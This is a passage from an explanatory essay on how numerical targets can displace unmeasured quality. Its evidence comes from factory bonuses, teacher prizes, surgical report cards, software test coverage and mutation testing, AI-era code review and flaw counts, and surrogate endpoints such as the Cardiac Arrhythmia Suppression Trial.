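Quality fell only among workers on a flat hourly wage. With the bonus, their output rose by 29% and their defects by 97%. Workers who already earned piece rates, a payment for each unit, produced only 4% more, with no statistically significant change in defects. Hong and colleagues speculate that these workers were already close to their limit. If the multitask model is right, they would also have given up some care for output before the experiment began. A new metric may therefore do most damage where nobody has previously rewarded output, and a study that begins after the metric is well established could miss that damage.

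Even so, output net of defects rose. That trade-off is worthwhile if a defect is a badly folded instruction sheet in an alarm clock's box, but not if it is a pump that stops without warning.

### Whether anyone is checking

Many earlier studies had found little or no loss of quality. Hong and colleagues argue that workers in most of these studies knew their employer could see the unrewarded part of the job. Hossain and List, in an earlier experiment at one of the same factories, offered a bonus for quantity on tasks where managers could observe quality, and quality held up. In another study, car windscreen fitters who were paid per windscreen had to replace faulty work at their own expense.

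An academic journal paid its referees to deliver their reports on time, and they became much faster. Their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before, but their reports to the authors, who did not know their names, became slightly shorter.

Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012), in *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, point out a problem that researchers will find hard to avoid. If researchers can get good data on quality, the employer probably can too, and can reward quality directly. Studies that rely on such data will therefore tend to miss workplaces where quality is hidden, where the multitask model predicts the most harm.

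Their own experiment gave the opposite result to the factory study. They hired 66 temporary workers for two days to fill envelopes for a charity appeal and complete the paperwork for each letter. Thirty-five earned a flat $9 an hour. The other 31 earned $8 an hour plus 20 cents per envelope, which came to about $10.60 an hour. The researchers had every envelope checked, at a cost no ordinary employer would have paid.

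Workers on piece rates averaged 0.20 paperwork errors per envelope, compared with 0.49 for the others. They also made serious errors, such as matching a letter with the wrong address, about once in 300 envelopes instead of once in 30, though this difference was only marginally significant after the researchers allowed for workers' characteristics and the day. But the piece rate didn't raise output, since those workers filled 13 envelopes an hour and the others filled 14. So the piece rate doesn't seem to have caused the harmful shift of effort described in the multitask model.

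Al-Ubaydli and colleagues attribute the better quality to what workers inferred from the pay scheme. An employer who pays by the envelope must be counting envelopes, so a temporary worker on their first morning may suspect that the employer also checks the contents. To test whether the workers were instead grateful for the higher pay, the researchers paid another group $18 an hour, double the usual rate, with no piece rate. This had little effect, so gratitude is unlikely to be the main explanation.

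In a more direct laboratory test of the idea, students played managers and workers for 40 rounds, in eighteen sessions of ten students each. Workers chose both quantity and quality, each either low (1) or high (2). A quarter of the managers could detect low quality, which triggered an automatic fine, and could offer piece rates for free. The rest could not detect low quality and had to give up 40 points to offer a piece rate. Workers saw the pay scheme but not which type of manager they had.

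In half the sessions managers chose the scheme. In the other half a computer chose at random, and everyone knew it, so a piece rate revealed nothing about the manager. These are the average results from the sessions in which students kept the same role throughout:

| Who chose the pay scheme | Quality with flat pay | Quality with a piece rate |
|---|---|---|
| A computer, at random | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| The manager | 1.3 | 1.8 |

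Quantity roughly doubled under piece rates in both cases. Quality fell when the pay scheme gave no information about whether the manager could check the work, and rose when the scheme suggested that the manager could.

This protection depends on workers' beliefs, which change with experience. A temporary worker has to guess what the employer can see, but an engineer who has spent ten years at the pump company knows whether the director can tell a good battery argument from a bad one. If the director can't, the engineer's position is closer to that of the factory workers in Fujian, or of the students whose pay a computer chose.

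### Whether the tasks compete

A reward can also increase the measured work without reducing other work, because the extra effort comes from spare time. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) studied 100 primary schools in western Kenya. A Dutch charity had picked 50 of them at random for a prize scheme in 1998 and 1999. Teachers could win prizes such as a suit or a tea set, worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary, if their school's pupils did well in district exams. Pupils who missed an exam received a very low score, so that teachers couldn't gain by keeping weak pupils away.

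By the second year, scores on the prize formula were 0.22 standard deviations higher in the schools with prizes. If the whole gain had come from better marks, a pupil in the middle of a group of a hundred would have overtaken about nine others.

 

About two-thirds of the gain came from persuading more of the enrolled pupils to sit the exam. On separate exams not linked to the prizes, the estimated second-year gain was close to zero, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate improvement.

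Teachers were still absent about one day in five and set no more homework, and just as many pupils dropped out. Teachers did hold more exam preparation sessions, where pupils learned not to leave multiple-choice questions blank. These sessions took place in the evenings, at weekends and in the holidays, so they didn't have to replace ordinary lessons. The metric rose with little sign of broader learning, but Glewwe and colleagues found no harm to anything the prizes didn't reward.

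The study also shows why researchers should be careful with people's accounts of their own behavior. Three-quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had set more homework because of the prizes, but their pupils' reports of homework showed no difference from those at other schools.

In a trial in India by Muralidharan and Sundararaman, however, paying teachers for test scores also improved scores in subjects that earned no reward, and on unfamiliar questions designed to test understanding. This could happen if progress in one subject helps with another, as when a child who reads better also does better in science. Glewwe and colleagues caution that some of the questions were multiple choice, so practice at taking tests may account for part of the gain.

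### Turning away the hardest cases

New York began publishing death rates for bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were, at the end of 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in 1992. Heart surgeons can improve their results by choosing whom to operate on, because they can see signs of danger that the adjustment leaves out.

In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) compared trends in these two states with trends elsewhere between 1987 and 1994. They used records from Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, on about 1.8 million heart attack patients and almost a million bypass patients. They measured how ill each patient was by the time the patient had spent in hospital during the previous year, or by the cost of that care.

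After publication, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania were 4% to 5% less ill than trends elsewhere would predict. The same was not true of heart attack patients, whom hospitals have little chance to select. They became more likely to have a bypass, but all the additional operations went to the healthier patients.

Whether care improved depends on which patients one counts. Among those who had a bypass, deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point. Among all heart attack patients, they rose by 0.45 points from a base of 33%, a change of borderline statistical significance. The clearest harm was to heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before. Their readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 points from a base of 9.4%.

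This looks like both gaming and displacement. Surgeons improved their figures by changing which patients they treated, so very ill people lost treatment even if no surgeon worked fewer hours. Publication also had a benefit, because more of the sickest heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better equipped to treat them.

Most other researchers have reached more favourable conclusions. The systematic review *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* covers 22 studies of death rates. Twelve found that publication helped, seven found no significant effect, two had mixed results, and only Dranove and colleagues found harm. But counting studies can't establish whether publication helps or harms patients, because any study that followed only patients who had the operation would miss those whom surgeons turned away.

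Surveys of surgeons have also had mixed results. Some suggest that published rates have little effect on decisions. But *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes one in which 66% of New York heart surgeons said they would be less likely to accept a high-risk bypass patient than an equally risky patient with a torn aorta. Nobody published results for operations on torn aortas.

Neither state adopted publication at random, so something else could have changed there at the same time. The shift towards healthier bypass patients persisted when Dranove and colleagues compared the two states only with their neighbours, and when they allowed for earlier trends. Their data cover at most four years of publication, and they accept that the long-run effects could be positive, for instance if weaker surgeons improve or leave.

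### From defects to disasters

The factory bonus lasted a day, the envelope job two days and the Kenyan prizes two years. Short trials may understate the response to a metric, since people need time to learn how to raise their score. In Kenya, the gain on the prize formula grew from 0.13 standard deviations in the first year to 0.22 in the second. But a longer trial also gives managers time to notice that quality is slipping, so a short one could instead overstate the response.

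The stakes in most of these experiments were small. No participant's career depended on the tea set, and a charity would lose at most one donation from a misaddressed envelope. Heart surgery has much higher stakes, but deaths among elderly heart attack patients are common enough for researchers to count.

Rare failures are much harder to study. Suppose a bonus doubled the rate of an accident that normally happens once in ten million hours of work. A workforce the size of the one in Fujian, with each person working 2,000 hours a year, would take about 200 years under the bonus to have ten such accidents.

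An experimenter could measure displacement without waiting for an accident by counting the precautions that engineers neglect, such as testing worn batteries as well as new ones. But the inspectors in these experiments already knew what a defect looked like. To check a safety argument in the same way, they would have to know which dangers the engineers should have thought of.

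## Software quality: test coverage, defect counts and the limits of testing

Researchers can judge a set of software tests without waiting for a real failure by planting faults in a program and counting how many the tests catch. They can then compare test coverage, the measure the pump company favoured, with this count, which approximates the tests' ability to find real faults.

Test coverage measures how much of the code the tests run, but tests can run a line without revealing what is wrong with it, even in a program of five lines.

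### Full coverage of a faulty alarm

Suppose the infusion pump uses this function to decide whether to sound its low-battery alarm:

```
def battery_alarm(minutes_left, plugged_in):
    alarm = False
    if minutes_left <= 2 and not plugged_in:
        alarm = True
    return alarm
```

The alarm should sound once 12 minutes of battery life remain, but the programmer typed 2. The company has four tests:

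| Test | Minutes left | Plugged in? | Correct result | Function's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | No | Alarm | Alarm |
| B | 1 | Yes | Silent | Silent |
| C | 60 | No | Silent | Silent |
| D | 60 | Yes | Silent | Silent |

Statement coverage is the share of executable statements that the tests run. Test A alone reaches 100%, because it sets off the alarm and so runs every statement.

Decision coverage, also called branch coverage, requires every decision in the program to be true at least once and false at least once during testing. Tests A and B achieve this, since the "if" condition is true in A and false in B.

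Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The "if" line has two conditions. Tests A and B differ only in whether the pump is plugged in, and tests A and C differ only in the minutes left. The outcome changes in both cases, so the three tests reach 100%. DO-178B, the predecessor of the DO-178C guidelines for airliner software, requires this level for the most critical programs. A stricter measure, multiple condition coverage, requires every combination of conditions, so it also needs test D.

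All four tests pass and every kind of coverage is 100%, but the patient gets two minutes' warning instead of twelve. A test with 10 minutes left would have exposed the mistake. It would not have raised coverage, though, so a team working towards the coverage figure would have no reason to write it.

Coverage also can't reveal missing code. If the pump overestimates the life of worn batteries because no programmer thought to correct for wear, the omission won't show up as an untested line.

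A test can run a line of code without checking the result, and the line still counts as covered. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) summarizes a study in which Zhang and Mesbah found that the number of assertions, the lines in a test that check results, was strongly correlated with how well tests of Java programs caught faults.

### Planting faults on purpose

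Mutation testing measures more directly how well tests find faults. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. If a test fails, it has "killed" that mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed, leaving out those that behave exactly like the original.

If a tool changed "and" to "or" in the alarm function, test B would fail because the alarm would sound while the pump was plugged in. If the tool changed 2 to 3, all four tests would still pass. An engineer who asked why that mutant survived would notice that no test uses a value near the threshold. To write one, the engineer would probably look up the required threshold and find that it is 12.

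Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, used mutants, which are copies of a program with small deliberate faults, to study how coverage relates to a test suite's ability to detect faults. They took five Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines and drew 31,000 random sets of 3 to 3,000 tests from those the developers had written. For each set they measured coverage and the share of mutants detected.

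Coverage correlated strongly with the number of mutants killed, partly because larger test sets have higher coverage and also kill more mutants. Across sets of all sizes, the correlations ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 means that ranking the sets by coverage gives the same order as ranking them by mutants killed. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only sets with the same number of tests, the correlation always fell, though by very different amounts. For Joda Time, a date-handling library, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the size of the set.

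Inozemtseva and Holmes also measured how thoroughly the tests examined the code they reached. For each set of tests, they considered only the mutants (copies of the program with small deliberate faults) whose altered code the tests ran, and counted how many the tests detected. Among test sets of the same size, coverage was generally a poor guide to this thoroughness, and more demanding kinds of coverage did little better than statement coverage. They advise developers to use coverage to find neglected parts of a program, not as a target.

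Other researchers dispute the method. At the same conference, Gopinath and colleagues reported that statement coverage was strongly correlated with the share of mutants killed across 250 Java projects. Adding the number of tests to their model did not improve it. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which Holmes co-wrote, argues that researchers shouldn't hold the number of tests constant. Developers raise coverage largely by adding tests, so fixing the number removes much of the variation researchers want to study. Developers also don't choose tests at random until they reach some total.

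Chen and colleagues found a further problem in a study by Papadakis and colleagues, which applied the same method to mutation scores and real faults. A set of tests either catches a fault or doesn't, and this limits how high a correlation can go. In one case, 23 of 6,068 tests could catch the fault, so a random tenth of the tests would include at least one of the 23 about 91% of the time. Because nearly every set succeeds, even an ideal measure of test quality can't have a correlation above 0.56, which researchers would usually call moderate.

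The criticism weakens the claim that coverage is nearly useless, but it doesn't make coverage a good target. A customer comparing two unfamiliar programs learns something if one has 90% coverage and the other 30%. But a manager who orders a team to go from 90% to 95% may get only shallow tests.

Inozemtseva and Holmes also suggest that aviation's MC/DC rule may add expense without improving quality. Their evidence for this is weaker, because aviation teams have to reach 100% coverage and the study's random sets of tests rarely reached very high levels. Some earlier studies had found a benefit only at those levels.

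### When an AI model writes the tests

AI models can now write tests in bulk. For *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026), Zhao, Zhou and Cohen had 11 models write about 101,000 tests for 318 pieces of Java code. Each piece had once contained a real bug, so the researchers could show the models either the faulty version or the corrected one.

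When the models were given correct code, those whose tests had higher coverage also tended to catch more mutants, which are bugs inserted deliberately to test the tests. Coverage therefore helped somewhat in choosing between models, even with the number of tests held constant. It helped much less in comparing sets of tests from a single model, where its correlation with catching real bugs was typically below 0.2. Coverage was unreliable when the code might already contain a bug that the tests were supposed to expose.

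This is probably because a model that sees only the code may assume the code behaves correctly. Given the faulty alarm function, it might write a test that expects silence when 10 minutes remain. That test would pass, and it would later fail if somebody corrected the 2 to 12. Mutation testing can't catch the error either, because it requires tests that already pass on the original program. To find it, a person or a model has to compare the code with what the pump is supposed to do.

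### Three billion hours without a failure

Even excellent tests can't demonstrate the reliability that the most critical systems need. Suppose a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). If it has just done so, the upper limit on λ at the usual 95% level is the rate at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

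e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

A thousand hours without failure therefore supports a claim of no more than three failures per thousand hours. Requirements for some safety-critical software are far stricter. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that a demand for less than one failure in a billion hours prompted their work on the subject. The testing times are as follows:

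| Highest acceptable failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | One copy running day and night | 1,000 copies at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

A single failure during testing would raise the last requirement from 3 billion hours to about 4.7 billion. If the engineers then fixed the fault, they would have a new program, and the hours spent testing the old one would no longer strictly count. The calculation also assumes that test conditions match those in use. A pump could run for years on a laboratory bench without ever having a worn battery and a blocked tube at the same time.

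A record without failures is also weak evidence about the future. Someone who first treats every failure rate as equally likely, and then sees a year without failure, should put the chance of another failure-free year at only 50%, and the chance of ten more at 9%.

Two papers from 1993 examined ways around the problem. One is to have separate teams write their own versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, two will fail in the same hour only about three times in ten billion hours. The company could test each version on 1,000 machines in less than two weeks.

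Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, object that nobody can justify assuming that the versions fail independently. Different teams can misread the same requirement or mishandle the same difficult case. If only one failure in a thousand affected all the versions together, the system would fail once in 100 million hours, ten times too often. Ruling that out by experiment would take about as many hours of testing as before. Butler and Finelli also consider the subjective arguments for independence too weak for engineers to treat it as an axiom. They reject reliability growth models too, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers fix bugs, because these models still require excessive testing.

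Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* also considers informal arguments from good engineering practice. Combining these arguments with tests and models seems to justify somewhat stronger claims, but not claims of one failure in a billion hours. So the problem affects safety cases as well as metrics. An argument that a program is that reliable may be correct, but there is no scientific way to show that it deserves so much confidence.

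Engineers can quantify more modest claims. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) gives at least one meaningful case in which they can measure a program's reliability, although Ashmore doubts that this will be practical for every program. He also worries about the opposite displacement, in which a company merely follows a standard when it could have measured reliability, and so may miss a chance to reduce the risk.

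### What aviation requires instead

Regulators have had to approve aircraft without full proof that their software is reliable. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, which relied on digital flight controls more than earlier airliners did. *Design for Validation*, a paper on building systems whose reliability engineers can check, reports that the authority's head of avionics, Brian Perry, admitted it couldn't fully verify the A320's software.

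Under DO-178C, companies provide evidence of how they designed and checked their software rather than demonstrating a failure rate. Engineers write down what the software must do, derive the design and code from those requirements, and keep records that link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They also review the requirements, design, code and tests. For the most critical software, someone other than the author must do many of these checks.

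Engineers following this process use coverage differently from the pump company. They first write tests from the requirements and then measure which code those tests failed to run. A gap may reveal a missing test, a missing requirement or code that shouldn't be there. The pump's alarm is required to start 10 to 15 minutes before the battery runs out. An engineer working from that requirement would naturally test the function at 10 minutes and find the typing error, whatever the coverage figure was.

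Rushby reports a good safety record for airliner software, which suggests that the process as a whole works but can't show how much the coverage rule contributes. The airliner case does show that an industry can insist on a countable metric and still pay for independent review. Both are conditions of approval, so a company can't avoid the review by achieving a higher coverage score.

### Code and flaw counts under AI

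AI has made some software metrics much easier to raise. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, using records of their AI use. Code-completion tools raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous ones.

Finished software increased much less than commits did. Developers who used AI started 50% more projects and published 30% more releases than those who did not, according to a summary by MIT Sloan. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately but total usage didn't rise. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. They estimate that AI and human effort are strong complements, so extra code does little when there are too few people to do the remaining work. A manager who measured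 progress by commits would have seen growth six times as large as the growth in releases.

There is a similar gap in security. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which uses its AI models to look for security flaws in important software. The company publishes running totals for the open-source part, software whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic (2026) gave these figures for 2 November:

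| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them, and fewer than one in fifty of the candidates. Anthropic says that human review limits how fast it can report flaws. It calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact than the number of confirmed flaws, although patches take a long time to appear.

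Critics and defenders cite different figures. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security firm VulnCheck, calls the results a staggering failure. Its count of 217 fixes comes from the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists only 7,349 of the findings. In *Glasswing* (2026), the German news site KIberblick compared the two sets of figures and concluded that VulnCheck's criticism is partly right but partly rests on a reading that Anthropic's data don't support. It also noted that the public totals exclude flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

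The most favorable figure is 94.2%, the share of reviewed flaws that the outside firms confirmed. It includes flaws that somebody had already reported and real bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. When Anthropic offered a scanning service directly to open-source projects, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, judged that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities, as VulnCheck notes. They accepted six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess nine. One project can't establish the true rate. But a security firm can confirm a bug that maintainers consider unimportant, so the same report can count as a success in one total and a failure in another.

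The ledger shows where checking has fallen behind, but it can't show whether harder forms of assurance were displaced. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports straight to maintainers without review by an outside firm, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. The maintainers then had to check these reports themselves. They may have taken the time from their own design reviews or from answering worthless reports, but the totals don't record which.

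### Whether targets have displaced review

Most of the evidence on coverage is about whether it is a valid measure. Researchers have compared thousands of sets of tests, but they haven't recorded how the engineers who wrote them divided their time. There therefore seems to be no direct evidence that coverage targets have reduced design review or hazard analysis. The closest study is about a target for output rather than coverage.

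In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The measure was the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that have been accepted) per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

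The company roughly reached its target after ten months. He and his colleagues looked for signs of gaming and found few. Developers could have raised the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the typical change grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

Review changed a great deal. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% of changes to about 84%. Because the company was also producing about 3.1 times as many changes, the percentages hide some of what happened. A rough calculation for every 100 changes in early 2025 gives the following:

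| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes proposed | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a human | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a human who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any human | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more code than before, so the metric didn't simply reduce the harder work. But review grew more slowly than the number of changes, and about nine times as many changes as before were merged without a human looking at them. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while approvals without comment doubled. The company defined success by the number of merged changes, which doesn't measure how they were reviewed.

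It is hard to say how far the target was responsible, because the study did not include a comparison company with the same tools but no target. Output rose only about 10% around the date of the announcement, and most of the gain came later as individual developers used AI more. Code that was easy to produce might have overwhelmed the reviewers even without a target.

It is also unclear whether the code got worse. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but they warn that these measures miss accidents and code that will be hard to maintain. The company has saved its engineers' time if automated reviewers catch the same faults as people did, but two weeks of bug fixes are unlikely to reveal a rare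 and serious fault that the reviewers miss.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organizations, most of them AI developers, and found that human review became less common as signs of automation increased. The review rate fell below 30% for contributors classed as fleet operators, compared with about 50% in early 2024. Changes that showed signs of AI use were typically 8 percentage points less likely to get human review than other changes, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. The gap may therefore partly reflect who uses AI and where they work.

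*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that 79% of the merged changes people had made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of the five AI agents it examined drew more comments on average than changes written by people. A study by He and colleagues also found about 9% more human comments on AI-written changes than on the same developer's other changes of similar size. Reviewers may examine AI-written code closely when they get to it but not have enough time to review all of it.

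He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review and how deeply, alongside any target for output. A target for the amount of review alone would be easy to meet. At the company they studied, people already approved about half of all changes without commenting.

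## Clinical trials: surrogate endpoints and survival

Medicine has better records than software engineering, where nobody recorded the design reviews that engineers might have done instead of trying to raise test coverage. Drug regulators publish the evidence behind each approval, and journals and trial registries show whether anyone later checked whether the drug helps patients live longer.

A surrogate endpoint is a quick measurement that a trial uses instead of measuring how long patients live or how they feel. Cancer trials mostly use response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by at least 30%, and progression-free survival, the time until a patient's tumour grows past a set threshold or the patient dies. Overall survival, the time until death from any cause, is as easy for an outsider to understand as either surrogate. So in cancer trials, a countable metric may displace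 another number that is slower and more expensive to collect, rather than an argument.

### Why trials use surrogates

Weir and Taylor (2022) explain in *Informed decision‐making* that surrogate endpoints make trials smaller, quicker and cheaper. This is because, when statisticians compare survival times, a trial's power to detect a difference depends mainly on how many events it records, not how many patients it enrols.

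Suppose a trial needs 300 events and enrols 600 patients on the same day. If half of them have progressed or died within six months, the trial can report progression-free survival then. If it takes 18 months for half of them to die, the overall survival result comes a year later. Recording 300 deaths in six months would require about 1,450 patients, assuming a constant death rate.

A company can also use the time a surrogate endpoint saves to seek a bigger market for its drug. In *Surrogate endpoints in oncology*, an opinion article, Kemp and Prasad (2017) compare two drugs for the same type of breast cancer. One company tested its drug on patients who had already relapsed, measured survival, and had a result after about three and a half years. The other trial measured progression-free survival in newly diagnosed patients, a larger group whose disease progresses more slowly, and took almost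 as long, at 40 months. This is only one pair of drugs, but it shows that a trial using a surrogate endpoint does not always finish much sooner than one measuring survival.

### How to validate a surrogate

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a valid surrogate is one for which a test of whether the drug affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. His main criterion is

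λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S)

where λ is the death rate at time t, S is the surrogate and Z is the treatment. Once we know what happened to a patient's tumour, knowing which treatment the patient received should tell us nothing more about the risk of death. The surrogate must also predict death, and a treatment that changes the surrogate must change the average risk of death.

An invented drug shows what the criterion rules out. It shrinks tumours in more patients, but its side effects shorten everyone's life by four months:

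| | Share whose tumours shrink | Survival if the tumour shrinks | Survival if it doesn't | Average survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the drug | 20% | 24 months | 12 months | 14.4 months |
| With the drug | 50% | 20 months | 8 months | 14.0 months |

In both groups, patients whose tumours shrink live a year longer than the others. The drug more than doubles the number of such patients but slightly shortens average survival. Tumour shrinkage fails Prentice's criterion for a surrogate endpoint because, among patients with the same tumour response, those on the drug die sooner.

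The criterion is hard to apply to real data. Researchers usually adjust for the surrogate and check that the drug's effect on the true outcome is no longer statistically significant. A small trial can pass this check because it has too few patients to detect an effect. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for trial designers, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

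Researchers now usually pool many trials and look at two correlations. The patient-level correlation shows whether patients who do well on the surrogate live longer. In the invented example this correlation is strong and would mislead anyone deciding whether to approve the drug. The trial-level correlation shows whether drugs with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on survival. To find it, researchers plot each trial as a point, with the drug's effect on the surrogate on one axis and its effect on survival on the other.

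Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care, known as IQWiG, advises on whether new drugs are better than existing ones. IQWiG's *Validity of surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2011) proposed cut-offs for the trial-level correlation, R, which apply in full only when the validation study is itself highly reliable:

| 95% confidence interval for R | Equivalent R² | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
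| Entirely at or above 0.85 | At least 0.72 | Valid |
| Anything in between | | Unclear |
| Entirely at or below 0.7 | At most 0.49 | Not valid |

R² is the share of the variation in survival effects that effects on the surrogate account for. Kemp and Prasad call the cut-offs arbitrary but useful, and IQWiG says that no threshold is generally accepted. It also warns that a surrogate validated for one disease or type of drug may fail for another.

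When the verdict is unclear, a large enough effect on the surrogate can still support a conclusion about survival. The smallest such effect is called the surrogate threshold effect. *Radiographic progression-free survival as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival* estimated it for a form of advanced prostate cancer, using 11 trials with 9,927 patients. A simple regression gave

ln(HR for death) = −0.041 + 0.334 × ln(HR for progression)

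where HR, the hazard ratio, is the event rate with the drug divided by the rate without it. A drug that halves the rate of progression should therefore cut the death rate by about 24%. The threshold was 0.85, so a trial would have to show, with its whole confidence interval below 0.85, that the drug slows progression. In the study's main type of model, R² for these trials was 0.69, with an interval from 0.39 to 0.87. That range runs from clearly invalid to clearly valid on IQWiG's scale, even with almost 10,000 patients.

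Few surrogates have been shown to correlate highly with survival. Kemp and Prasad cite a review of 65 pairings of a surrogate with survival in particular cancers, which found a high correlation in only 15. Between 2009 and 2014, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 55 cancer treatments based on surrogates. Of these approvals, 36 relied on a surrogate with no published trial-level validation study, and only three relied on one that correlated highly with survival.

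### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The best-known failure of a surrogate endpoint comes from heart medicine. After a heart attack, many survivors have extra, early heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and these patients are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppressed these beats, expecting this to prevent deaths.

Companies had won approval for antiarrhythmic drugs by showing that they suppressed extra heartbeats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) retells the philosopher Bennett Holman's account of how this became the standard. The FDA and the drug companies held a conference to decide whether trials should measure deaths or only suppression of the beats. Suppression was cheaper to study, and most of the speakers favoured it. Several FDA staff acknowledged that suppression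 didn't guarantee any benefit to patients, but the agency accepted it as the standard. Even Bernard Lown, a cardiologist who believed that the extra beats led to sudden death, had warned that only a minority of patients needed treatment for them. Leefmann assumes Holman's account is correct and doesn't test it.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began in 1987 with US government funding. It enrolled people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. Doctors first tried up to three drugs on each patient, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, while a portable monitor recorded the heartbeat. By the end of March 1989, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), a drug had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of 2,309 patients. Only these patients entered the main comparison, which randomly assigned each of them to the drug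 that had worked for them or to a placebo. The drugs had been approved because they suppressed extra beats, so by that standard they had already succeeded in every patient in the comparison.

The original design was one-sided, meaning it allowed for the drugs to help or do nothing, but not to do harm. Gøtzsche, Smith and Rennie explain that the cardiologists couldn't imagine that the treatment might be harmful.

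In April 1989 the investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many patients were dying. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to the final analysis reported in NEJM Journal Watch (1991). The difference is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
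|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

Most of the extra deaths came from disturbed heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. Doctors had little warning, because fainting, heart failure and other non-fatal problems were about equally common in both groups. A doctor with 20 such patients would expect fewer than one death in ten months without the drugs and fewer than two with them. Nobody could detect that difference in a single practice, especially among people who had recently had heart attacks, and the monitor readings would have looked excellent.

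Patients with more extra beats did die more often, but this correlation misled doctors because it came from comparing patients with one another, which couldn't show what would happen if a drug removed the beats. A badly damaged heart might cause both the extra beats and the sudden death, in which case suppressing the beats would leave the damage unchanged. This would be causal Goodhart, where acting on a number breaks its link with the goal. The drugs must also have harmed patients in some other way, since otherwise the two groups would have died at similar rates, but the investigators didn't know how.

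A second trial continued with moricizine and also ended early. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, an account of both trials, reports excess deaths in the first two weeks of treatment and little chance of long-term benefit.

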